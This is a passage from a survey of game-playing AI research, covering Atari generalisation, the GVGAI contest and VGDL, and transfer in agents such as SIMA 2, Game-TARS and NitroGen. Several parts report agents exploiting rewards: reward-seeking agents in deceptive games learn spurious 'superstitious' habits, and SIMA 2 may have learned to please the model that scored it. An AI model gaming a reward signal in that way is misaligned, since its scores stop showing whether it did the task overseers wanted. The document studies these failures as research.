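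The comparison favours people. They always played the original first, so some of their improvement may be practice. They also had a lifetime of experience with roads and balls, whereas the agents had seen only one version of one game. But neither point explains why the agents got worse when a game got easier. The simplest explanation is that the agents had learned habits that worked only in the exact game they trained on. All of them had trained with sticky actions, so that safeguard against memorised routes does not prevent this kind of overfitting.

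Giving agents a list of objects helped mostly with changes of colour, but didn't solve the problem when the rules or movements changed. The researchers also warn that future agents could overfit to HackAtari's own variations once it becomes popular.

Lintunen and Machado offer some evidence that parts of what an agent learns may carry over to new situations even when its play as a whole would not. Their agent, Wayfarer, discovers skills that last many frames, such as going right and down a ladder. They took two skills it had learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and tried them in rooms it had never visited. Following these skills without further training, the agent still used ladders and ropes and avoided the skulls. Lintunen and Machado chose these two examples and call such evidence anecdotal. The new rooms also keep the old graphics and controls.

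### Two hours of practice

In 2026 researchers mostly use Atari to measure how quickly an agent learns. The usual test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames of each game, or just under two hours of play. The human expert in Mnih's 2013 study practised for about as long.

Many of the strongest agents learn a model of the game and practise inside it, which lets them learn more from each real frame. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 156.6% of the human level and a median of 71.3%, up from 125% and 49% for DreamerV3, a well-known agent of this kind from 2023. The mean is well above the human level, but the agent scores below that level on at least half of the games.

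The scores of individual games show how uneven the results still are. This table combines the scores of a recent agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) with the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026):

| Game | Random | Human | NASDAQ | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 624% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 53% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 13 | 44% |
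| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,183 | 14% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,187.5 | 4,880 | 7% |

Freeway is a small version of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. The chicken earns a point only when it crosses the whole road, which random play almost never achieves in two hours. DreamerV3 scores zero on it, and NASDAQ's average is taken over scores that range from zero to nearly the human level.

The hardest games remain hard even with much more training. Lintunen and Machado trained an agent called Wayfarer for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, on the ten games that Agent57's designers had selected. Its skills cut the number of decisions before the first key in Montezuma's Revenge from about 70 to a handful, and it beat comparable agents overall. But it averaged only 54% of the human reference score, and neither it nor the comparable agents scored above zero on Pitfall!. Agent57 had passed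 the human level on all ten games, although it used up to 450 times as many frames.

Atari has also become a test for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models have broad knowledge but no training on the particular game. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained separately on each game beat them on 14 of 16 games. Each run lasted only 30 seconds, so the result mostly reflects quick reactions to moving objects, the skill that game-specific training develops best. Finding a key that takes 70 correct decisions to reach would test a different ability.

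## General Video Game AI and games unseen in advance, 2013 to 2026

Researchers using Atari games improved their agents on the same games that tested them, because the collection is fixed and public. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, tested each year's entries on new games that its organisers kept secret. Most winners switched between several search methods, and no method did best on every game. Agents that had to learn without a simulator did much worse, although people can learn games of this kind in minutes.

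### A game in twenty lines

A contest that needs new games every year is practical only if games are quick to write. In 2013 researchers proposed the Video Game Description Language (VGDL) for this purpose, and Tom Schaul wrote the first software that could run it. A VGDL game is a short text in four parts, plus one or more level maps. The example below is simplified from a game in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026). The player has to fetch a key and take it to the exit.

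```
SpriteSet
  wall   > Immovable
  key    > Immovable
  exit   > Door
  avatar > MovingAvatar
    nokey   >
    withkey >
LevelMapping
  w > wall
  A > nokey
  k > key
  e > exit
InteractionSet
  avatar wall  > stepBack
  nokey exit   > stepBack
  nokey key    > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True scoreChange=1
  exit withkey > killSprite scoreChange=2
TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=exit limit=0 win=True
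  Timeout limit=1000 win=False
```

A level for this game could look like this:

```
wwwwww
wA..ew
w.ww.w
w...kw
wwwwww
```

Sprites are the objects in the game. The avatar is the sprite the player controls, and here it has two forms, with and without the key. The level mapping defines which sprite each letter on the map stands for. Each collision rule specifies two kinds of sprite and what happens to the first when they touch. The last part defines when the game ends.

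In this level the exit is three squares to the right of the avatar. If the player goes straight there, the third move fails, because an avatar without the key has to step back. The player can instead reach the key by going down twice and right three times. The key disappears, the avatar changes form and the score rises by 1. The avatar then moves up twice to the exit, which disappears and adds 2 points. No exits remain, so the player wins in seven moves with 3 points.

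Small edits produce new games. Adding a monster that moves at random and kills the avatar on contact would make this game similar to Zelda, one of the framework's standard games. By 2020 the collection had grown to more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020).

### How the contest worked

Perez-Liebana and colleagues rewrote Schaul's software in Java and organised the contest. They grouped the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants developed their agents on public sets. They could also submit an agent to see how it ranked on a validation set, but they could not see the games in that set. The organisers used a secret test set to decide the result.

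The agents had no access to the VGDL text. At every tick, an agent received the score, the state of its avatar, a history of collisions and the position of each sprite. Each sprite had a type number and a broad category, such as "resource" or "portal", but no name. In the key game, an agent had no label identifying the object in the corner as a key, but it could use its forward model to simulate walking there and detect that the score went up.

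An agent had one second to prepare for each game and 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If it took longer than 40 milliseconds, the avatar did nothing that tick, and if it took more than 50, the organisers disqualified the agent.

For each game, the organisers ranked the agents by their share of wins, then by score, then by time. The top ten received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the agent with the most points over the ten games won. This system rewards breadth, since an agent that comes fourth on every game gets 120 points, while one that comes first on four games and outside the top ten on the other six gets 100. But the points reflect only rank, so an agent can get all 25 for a game it usually loses if the others lose it more often.

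Adrien Couëtoux won the first contest in 2014. The sample Monte Carlo tree search program that the organisers supplied as a starting point came third out of 18, so most entrants had failed to improve on a standard method.

### How the strongest agents searched

Couëtoux's agent, OLETS, is a variant of tree search designed to cope with chance. Ordinary tree search can store a game state at each point in its tree. If a monster stepped left the first time the search reached that point, every later simulation from there starts with the monster on the left. OLETS stores only the actions and replays them from the current state each time, so its averages cover many possible movements of the monster. It also uses no random play-outs. It rates an action by a weighted sum of its average result and the best rating among the actions that could follow. If the average is 0.2 and the best follow-up is rated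 0.9, equal weights give 0.55. A promising continuation can therefore stand out even if most of the others are bad.

Rolling-horizon evolution uses the forward model without building a tree. It applies the idea of neuroevolution to plans instead of networks:

1. The agent generates a population of random action sequences. The organisers' example program uses ten sequences of ten actions.
2. It simulates each sequence and takes the value of the final state as its fitness.
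3. It produces new sequences by mixing good ones and changing an action at random, and repeats this until time runs out.
4. It plays the first action of the best sequence, then plans again at the next tick.

In the key game, a sequence that starts with down, down, right, right, right gains a point, so it scores higher than one that keeps bumping into the locked exit. The agent would play "down" and replan. A common improvement keeps the old population of sequences, removes the action just played from each and adds a random one at the end. Combined with random play-outs after each sequence, this raised the win rate by 20 percentage points in one set of experiments that Perez-Liebana and colleagues review. Another group, using different games, found no benefit from keeping the population.

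A third method, Iterated Width, searches systematically and keeps a list of simple facts that have been true so far, such as "the avatar is on this square". It discards any state that adds no fact to the list. Seven moves in four directions give 4⁷, or 16,384, possible sequences, but in the small key game Iterated Width would keep only about twenty states, roughly one for each square without the key and one for each square with it.

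Iterated Width has trouble with puzzles such as pushing a box round a corner, where the avatar has to walk back over old squares to get behind the box. The search drops those positions because the avatar has already visited them, even though the combination of box and avatar positions is new. A version that keeps track of pairs of facts solves this, but has far more states to examine. YBCriber, an agent based on Iterated Width, won one of the 2015 events.

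The most successful agent, YOLOBOT, won four of the eight single-player events held from 2014 to 2018. It is a portfolio, a program that contains several methods and chooses between them. It starts with a best-first search, which, like A*, explores the most promising states first, and switches to Monte Carlo tree search if it finds that the game involves chance. An agent can detect chance by advancing two copies of the same state with the same action and comparing the results. Another portfolio, Return42, won one of the eight events, using A* in games without chance and random walks in the rest.

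### No best algorithm

Portfolios do well because their methods fail on different games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues list many improvements to tree search, most of which help on some games and have no effect or do harm on others. For example, repeating each action several times lets the search look further ahead. This lowered tree search's average performance on games with realistic physics, but in a few of those games, tree search lost every time without it.

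The short time limit is only part of the difficulty. When a researcher gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times as much computation, its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often rather than won more often.

*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) treats the choice of agent as a research problem. With dozens of agents, over a hundred games and a good deal of chance, finding the best agent for each game takes a very large number of trials. In earlier work, programs that used a simpler method, picking an agent based on the game's features, won more often than any single agent.

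This success reflects the designers' understanding more than the agents'. YOLOBOT's designers knew that some VGDL games involve chance and others don't, and which search method suits each kind. The program applies that knowledge well to games it has never played, but it didn't work out the distinction itself.

### Two players

In 2016 the organisers added a contest for two players who move at the same time. Some games were competitive and others cooperative, and the agents were not told which. The forward model needed an action for each player, so an agent had to guess the other player's move to simulate anything.

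Tree search did better in cooperative games and in games where the players have different roles. Evolutionary methods did better in puzzles that require a particular long sequence of moves. An evolutionary agent, Number27, won one of the two events in 2016 but came only fourth in the overall championship, which shows how much the choice of games could affect the results. A version of OLETS won the 2016 championship and won again in 2018. Perez-Liebana and colleagues take this repeat win as a sign that the problem needed more work.

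Most entrants assumed that the other player would move at random. A later experiment compared nine assumptions about the opponent, and two did better than assuming random moves. One used action probabilities learned from 20 other games, and the other used all of the opponent's earlier actions in the current game.

### Games that mislead reward-seekers

Researchers also tested the agents for weaknesses, in 2016 by giving them a forward model that sometimes returned false information. In *Deceptive Games* (2018), Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues kept the model correct but designed games in which pursuing the obvious rewards leads to poor results. They ran 36 agents ten times on each of 11 levels and counted the runs in which the agent played the way they considered rational. The table shows the results for seven of the levels.

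| Level | The trap | Rational runs out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| WaferThinMints, no exit | Each item is worth a point, but the tenth kills the player | 235 |
| Butterflies | Catching them all quickly leaves fewer to catch | 158 |
| Flower | A flower picked early is worth little | 133 |
| Invest | The player must give up points to gain more later | 124 |
| WaferThinMints, with exit | As above, but the player can leave early | 48 |
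| SisterSaviour | Killing hostages pays at once but leads to defeat | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda, first level | The safe exit is worth far less than the dangerous one | 4 |

The top agent overall, IceLab, played rationally at least once on eight levels. On Butterflies it succeeded in two of ten runs, while a simple greedy search that ranked 33rd succeeded in nine. In WaferThinMints without an exit, most agents stopped eating in time, but a few otherwise decent ones almost never did. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these agents had formed a general rule that the items were good. They conclude that someone could design a game to defeat any agent on the list.

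Some of these failures are questionable. In DeceptiZelda and the second version of WaferThinMints, an agent that takes the nearest exit wins with a low score. The competition ranks wins above score, so the agent's designers had good reason to make it do that. SisterSaviour is a fairer test because an agent that kills the hostages gets 2 points for each instead of 1, but can no longer defeat the enemies and eventually loses.

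Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained deep learning agents on four of these games with A2C, a standard method. In Flower, the agent found a circuit through all the flowers, but its score fell as it became so fast that the flowers no longer had time to grow. It averaged 229 points, against 605 for an A* agent with a forward model.

In Invest, the agent gave 3 points to a banker, who would return 5 after 30 ticks. It then walked to a far corner, waited there, and ran back to invest again when the banker reappeared. Waiting beside the banker would have been quicker. The walk did not cause the reward, but it took about as long as the delay, and Bontrager and colleagues think the agent had learned that touching the corner after investing brings one. All five training runs produced this habit. The agent still outscored five of the six planning agents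 in the comparison.

### Without a forward model

In a separate learning track, agents had no forward model. A basic Q-learning program won the 2017 contest, in which agents had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game before the organisers scored them on the other two.

In 2018 the organisers published three games with two levels each and let people train their agents for as long as they liked. Three further levels of each game remained secret, so the agents faced new levels but not new games. Only two programs entered, both from a group in Frankfurt. These are scores on the hidden levels of one game, with the organisers' own test agents for comparison:

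| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| A2C | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Winning entry | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random play | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, with a forward model | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

DQN beat even OLETS on level 3, which closely resembles one of the training levels, but it did about as badly as random play on the other two levels. This is a clear case of overfitting. The winning entry was hardly better than random play on any of the games.

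Learning agents look stronger when the test uses the level they trained on. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, gave three deep learning methods a million frames on the first level of each of eight games. This table compares the best of them with the best of three kinds of planning agent on six of the games:

| Game | Random play | Best planning agent | Best learning agent |
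|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile Command | −2.2 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 17.2 | 638 | 1,200 |
| Boulder Dash | 1.4 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Zelda | −5.2 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Superman | 4 | 6,699 | 800 |

Torrado and colleagues point out that the comparison gives each side a different advantage. The learning agents had hours of practice on the exact level, while the planning agents had a simulator but no practice. The planning scores also come from earlier work and are for the best agent of each kind.

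The learning agents did poorly when rewards were rare or delayed. In Frogs, the only reward comes from reaching the far side, so the learning agents never found a reward to learn from. Superman gives no points for catching a villain until the player delivers him to jail, and the learning agents could not repeat their occasional successes. Seaquest gives frequent rewards, and the learning agents beat the search agents in that game.

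An agent can also try to learn the missing forward model. One such program beat the 2017 winner under the same rules, but Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that it still played far worse than the best agents that had the real model. Similarly, in the Mario competitions, an accurate copy of the game's physics made search very strong.

### People, networks and a theory builder

People have no forward model either, yet they learn these games quickly. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly, using 300 people and 90 games. Some games came from GVGAI, and others were made in the same style or by changing the rules of existing ones. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The players knew only which buttons they could press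 and that each game had several levels.

The researchers compared them with deep Q-learning agents and with a program of their own called EMPA, which builds a theory of the game as it plays. It has three parts:

- A modelling component considers possible VGDL descriptions of the game and prefers those that best explain what it has seen.
- An exploring component sets goals that would reveal more, usually to bring together two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
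- A planning component uses the best description so far as a forward model and searches for a way to win or to reach one of those goals.

The modelling component uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

Here θ is a possible description of the game, s is the sequence of observed states and a is the sequence of actions taken. Under the formula, a description becomes more probable the better it predicts the observed states. EMPA starts by treating all descriptions as equally probable, so their relative probabilities then depend only on how well they fit the evidence. If EMPA touches a brown block in the key game and the block disappears, every description in which brown blocks act as walls immediately becomes implausible.

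This table gives the number of steps, or actions, that each kind of player needed. The networks had a million steps per game.

| Game | People | EMPA | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait: push boxes into holes to reach a key | median about the same as EMPA | all five levels in under 1,000 | two levels in 250,000, then no more |
| Zelda | all levels within 500 | all levels within 500 | four levels in 100,000, never the fifth |
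| Zelda with three keys | all levels within 2,000 | all levels within 2,000 | 800,000 to reach the third level, then no further |
| Butterflies | best players about the same as EMPA | all five levels within 1,000 | four levels in 20,000, never the fifth |

To compare players across games, Tsividis and colleagues defined learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

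A player who completes all five levels of Zelda in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. One who completes four in 100,000 steps scores 0.8 × 4/100,000 = 0.000032, about 300 times less. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games. The deep Q-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. A stronger network agent, Rainbow, did no better on average.

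The networks were bound to look slow here because people usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when such agents are still acting at random. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the gap as a measure of how much there is to gain from building in human-like knowledge.

EMPA had a large advantage because its hypotheses and the games were both written in VGDL, so the correct description was almost always among those it could consider. Finding a good one quickly is still an achievement, since there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions with only ten kinds of object. EMPA also received a list of objects and collisions instead of an image, and the game paused until it moved, while people had to play in real time. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in games that fit its hypotheses less closely.

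When random moves replaced its exploration, EMPA failed on about as many games as deep Q-learning did. EMPA therefore needed to look for evidence about a game as well as have the right language for describing it.

### Language models read the rules

A language model can play these games without being trained on them, since the rules can be given to it in words. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea, *GVGAI-LLM*, and later expanded it to 118 games. At each step the model receives an English translation of the VGDL rules, a map in text characters, a key to the symbols, the avatar's position and the available actions, and it answers with one action. It has no forward model and, in the standard version, no record of its earlier moves.

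Telling the agent the rules removes the main difficulty of the original contest, which was discovering them. Even so, the small model GPT-4o-mini won only about 10% of its runs and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues then tested nine models on six games, with 25 runs per game. The table compares the win rates of four of these models with those of OLETS, which had a forward model but was not given the rules.

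| Agent | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Sokoban | Sokoban, human-made levels | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the failures and judge the search agents strongest overall, but Gemini 3 Flash and OLETS both average 54% over the six games. OLETS is better at dodging and shooting, while Gemini is better at finding routes and solving box-pushing puzzles. No language model won a single run of Boulder Dash, where the player has to plan a route through the earth while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. Far more capable models were available by December 2026, so this result applies only to the models tested.

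The models made three typical kinds of error:

- They misread the map, for example by confusing rows with columns or treating distant objects as neighbours.
- They lost track of objects that change form. When the avatar picks up a key, its symbol changes from "nokey" to "withkey", and some models then behaved as if the avatar had disappeared.
- They chose actions that achieved nothing. Some stood still beside a useful object. Others kept walking into a wall between the avatar and a key, and lost runs averaged 137 consecutive steps of this kind, compared with 14 in runs that the model won.

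The test's design probably contributes to the last error. A model with no memory gets the same map again after bumping into a wall, with nothing to show that the move failed. But adding a history of play did not reliably help. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate in Aliens from 16% to 64%, but lowered o3-mini's in Zelda from 72% to 40%.

Jiwatode and colleagues isolated route-finding by writing three games without enemies, including the key game above, with levels that grow from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 squares. They tested four small Qwen3 models that people can run on their own computers. Letting the models reason in text before answering raised their win rate from 8% to 43%, and the largest model's from 14% to 70%. It also increased the average time per move from half a second to 86 seconds, about 2,000 times the limit in the original contest.

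Asking the models for ten moves at once instead of one raised their average win rate from 18% to 31% and saved time. A structured description of the game's causes and effects made almost no difference on average. The models were also poor at stating the avatar's coordinates, even in games they could win, so they may navigate by what is next to the avatar without working out its exact position. A* would solve all these mazes easily, so the results are best read as evidence of small models' weaknesses, not of the games' difficulty.

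The standard GVGAI games no longer count as unseen for a language model, because their rules and levels have been on the internet for years and may have been in its training data. The human-made Sokoban levels come from a well-known public collection, which makes DeepSeek's 24% on them harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that VGDL makes it easy to generate new games, and a test that used only such games would avoid this problem.

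### Are the games too alike?

Even a secret VGDL game is familiar in many ways. It takes place on a small two-dimensional grid, usually all visible. The player has at most six actions, almost everything happens when two objects touch, and the game ends when a timer runs out or certain objects appear or disappear. Anderson and colleagues, who work with the framework, note that the games have similar levels of complexity. An agent could therefore do well on unseen games by exploiting what they all share.

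The contest results suggest that the games are not nearly interchangeable, since no agent leads on all of them. Different methods fail on Frogs, Boulder Dash and Sokoban, for different reasons. But this shows only that the games vary in ways that affect search algorithms. They could still leave out most of what a player has to deal with elsewhere, such as hidden information, language or a goal that is hard to recognise.

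EMPA is the best evidence for the objection. It was built with just 14 types of interaction and the assumption that every win or loss depends on the number of some object reaching zero. With that small vocabulary, it learned most of the 90 games about as efficiently as people did. People were not given the vocabulary, and they can also learn card games, sports and board games, which EMPA cannot describe.

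Because the contest's games are secret, entrants cannot tailor an agent to a single game, but they can still tailor it to VGDL. A high rank is good evidence that an agent can handle new grid games when it has a simulator, but little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar game with different controls and a different kind of goal.

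## Learning that carries over to new levels and new games, 2015 to 2026

In GVGAI's learning track, DQN did well only on the hidden level that resembled its training levels. Researchers have studied this weakness separately for new levels and new games. Training on some levels of a game helps on its other levels, but an agent may need thousands of them before it does equally well on levels it has and hasn't seen. Training on some games often helps on a new game if it looks and plays like the old ones. Since 2025, agents trained on huge amounts of gameplay have completed tasks in games they had never played, but most of these games closely resembled ones in the training set.

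### How to measure it

To test whether learning carries over to new levels, researchers train an agent on one set of levels, stop the training, and compare its scores on those levels with its scores on new ones. The difference is called the generalisation gap. An agent that finishes 95% of its training levels and 65% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points, a sign of overfitting.

For a new game, the simplest measure is zero-shot success, the share of tasks that the agent completes without any training on that game. Another measure is faster learning. The agent practises the new game, and so does an identical network that starts with random weights. If the experienced agent then completes 50% of the tasks and the other network 40%, the earlier training raised success by 10 percentage points, a relative improvement of 25%. If the experienced agent does worse, researchers call it negative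 transfer, which can happen when old habits interfere. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a good result came from the earlier games or just from practice on the new one.

### New levels of the same game

In 2018 OpenAI ran a contest on Sega's Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player runs and jumps through long levels full of slopes, loops and enemies. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) describe the underlying test in *Gotta Learn Fast*. They split 58 levels into 47 for training and 11 for testing. On each test level an agent could make a million decisions, about 18 hours of play. Its score was its average over the whole period, so it had to learn quickly to score well. A perfect run was worth about 10,000 points, mostly for distance.

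| Learning method | Started from scratch | Trained on the 47 levels first |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |

Earlier training doubled the score of PPO, a widely used learning method, but hardly helped Rainbow, an improved DQN. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for an hour, averaged 7,438. In the contest, which used secret levels made for it, the winning team scored 4,692, compared with 3,498 for a Rainbow agent without earlier training.

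Sonic has too few levels to show how many an agent must train on to play well on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore wrote CoinRun, a simple platform game that can generate any number of levels. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on unlimited levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted badly, and even the agent trained on 16,000 did better on those levels than on new ones. The agent trained on unlimited levels did best on new levels.

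The same group then built Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap. In another experiment, they gave agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became good at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

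These results weaken any claim based on an agent's score on the level it trained on, as in the Mario learning track and Torrado and colleagues' GVGAI tests. Such a score is almost no evidence of how the agent would play another level. Even training on thousands of levels prepares an agent only for the kinds of change it has practised. Luo and colleagues point to experiments in which agents failed when researchers switched an Atari game to another of its built-in modes, which can change the rules as well as the layout.

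### One network for several Atari games

The first attempts to carry learning from one game to another used Atari games. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a separate DQN on each of several games, then trained a single network to imitate all of those DQNs. When they used that network as the starting point for new games, it learned Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball clearly faster than a network that started from scratch. This pretraining did not help consistently on the other new games they tried.

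A network trained on a new game usually loses its skill at the old one, because the training overwrites its weights. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Progressive Neural Networks* by freezing the old network and adding a new one beside it, with connections that let the new network use features the old one had learned. After training on up to three games, these networks showed positive transfer on 8 of 12 new games and negative transfer on 2.

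DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. But when the team left the Atari game Boxing out of the initial training and then trained the network on it, every pre-trained version did worse than a network that started from random weights. The team suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

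*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* reported a better result in the same year. A single network learned 41 Atari games from recordings, then trained on a small amount of recorded play from five others. On those five, it did better than a standard method that started from scratch. The five games were new to the network, but they had the same joystick and blocky graphics as the other 41.

### Agents trained on recorded play

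Modern commercial games differ from each other much more than Atari games do. Agents for these games therefore use the same screen and controls as a human player, and learn mostly by imitating recordings of people playing.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 learned from recordings of people playing seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, on the recordings, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in the same ten environments. The agent writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, which software passes to the game.

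The Chinese company ByteDance trained Game-TARS on more than 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), over 90% of the actions in such recordings repeat the previous one, so an agent can imitate people fairly accurately by never changing what it does. The developers therefore made each successive repetition count half as much, so the first press of a key counts as 1, the next moment of holding it as ½, and the next as ¼. This reduced the agent's overall accuracy at predicting human actions from 59% to 47%, but raised it from 12% to 39% when the action changed. Success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

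Game-TARS also tended to press familiar keys, such as W for "forward", even when a game used different ones. During training, the developers reassigned keys at random and told the model what each one did, so it had to read the instructions. This helps prepare it for new games, which often have new controls.

Online video is a cheaper source of data. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, NitroGen, on videos whose makers display their gamepad in a corner of the screen. Software identified the button presses with 96% accuracy, and the team then hid the gamepad so that the agent couldn't copy from it. After discarding stretches in which players did little, they had 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. NitroGen takes a single image and outputs the next 16 actions. It can't follow instructions or plan far ahead.

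| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | NVIDIA and university researchers |
| Training games | 7 commercial games, 3 research environments | about 500 | more than 1,000 |
| Controls | keyboard and mouse | keyboard and mouse | gamepad |
| Main tests on new games | ASKA, Minecraft | four browser games, Doom | two games, after practice |
| Human comparison there | first-time players | first-time players | none |

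### First attempts at a new game

The SIMA Team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training. ASKA is a survival game about building a Viking village, and the Minecraft test consists of 50 tasks such as mining coal or fighting a zombie. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks at least some of the time, while SIMA 1 completed only two. The agent tried each task from 15 different starting conditions, and a task counted among the 26 even if the agent failed from most of them, so its overall success rate could be well below 52%.

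For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. They succeeded on about 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA and 19% of 16 tasks in Minecraft. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a first-time player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, and the agent tended to explore badly.

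The team also counted only first attempts in this comparison, because a person could learn the game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory and needs further training to improve in this way, so later attempts would have favored people. In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to experienced players. But some of those tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits.

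SIMA 2 can also practise a new game without human recordings. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, it first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter, but by the end of training it passed them all and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. However, the model that gave those scores also guided the training, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. It is more convincing that the improved agent, with a person giving instructions, got much further in ASKA and built a shelter within an hour.

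Game-TARS was tested on four browser games that involve racing, jumping, endless running and flying. It beat first-time human players at jumping and flying, and came close in most of the rest. These results compare its best score from at least five runs with the best score among at least four people, so they don't show how well either side usually plays. Two of the tests lasted only 20 seconds. The games also paused while the agent computed its next action, an advantage human players don't get.

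Pausing a game can greatly raise a model's score. Luo and colleagues compared the language model GPT-5.6 Sol with Gamer, a smaller model trained on about 2,400 hours of play, on four public game tests. Without pauses, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 34.5 points to 17.6, while Gamer's fell by 4.4 points to 29.5. Game-TARS's results with pauses are therefore evidence that it chooses sensible actions in a new game, but weak evidence that it could keep up with a person.

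### How much the earlier games helped

An agent built on a language model may succeed in a new game because of the text the model was trained on rather than the games the agent has played. To check this, the SIMA Team tested Gemini models without game training. The models succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training environments, so training on recordings of play clearly mattered there. The team did not report the same comparison for ASKA or Minecraft, where it would have measured transfer to new games.

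General-purpose models have since improved a great deal. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 82.7% and 74.3% of the Minecraft tasks tested. Game-TARS, which had trained on Minecraft, had scored 64.5%. Competent play on this kind of task no longer requires special training, though the SIMA Team may have been right that it did for the models of 2025.

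ByteDance's own experiments give some evidence that training on one game can improve play in another. A version of Game-TARS with less training succeeded on 42% of Minecraft tasks. Adding a large amount of data from other games raised this to 65%, and adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. The versions with more data also trained for longer, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Every version trained on Minecraft, so this is evidence of transfer to a familiar game.

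NitroGen's main test, on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, also doesn't show whether learning carries over to new games, because the team did not keep those games out of training. It is better evidence about new levels, since the agent did about as well in games that generate a new layout each time as in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorised.

To test transfer to a new game, Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all the games but one, then let it practise the one left out. They compared it with an identical network that had the same practice but no earlier training. They ran the test on two games, and the earlier training improved task completion by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative improvements, so a 25% gain could mean going from 40% to 50%.

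The benefit in the role-playing game depended on the task. With 30 hours of practice data, combat improved by 52%, navigation by 25%, and tasks specific to that game by only 5%. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of NitroGen's training hours, so its training included many similar fights.

### Training games written by programs

Two projects from November 2026 suggest that agents may not need recordings of people playing. Liu and colleagues, mostly at the games company Roblox, had a language model write 41 small games, each designed to practise a skill such as aiming or dodging. For each game, the model also wrote a program that plays well by reading exact positions from the game's internal data. An agent called Script2Play then learned to imitate these programs from the screen alone. It trained on 150 hours of such play, including 27 hours of Minecraft.

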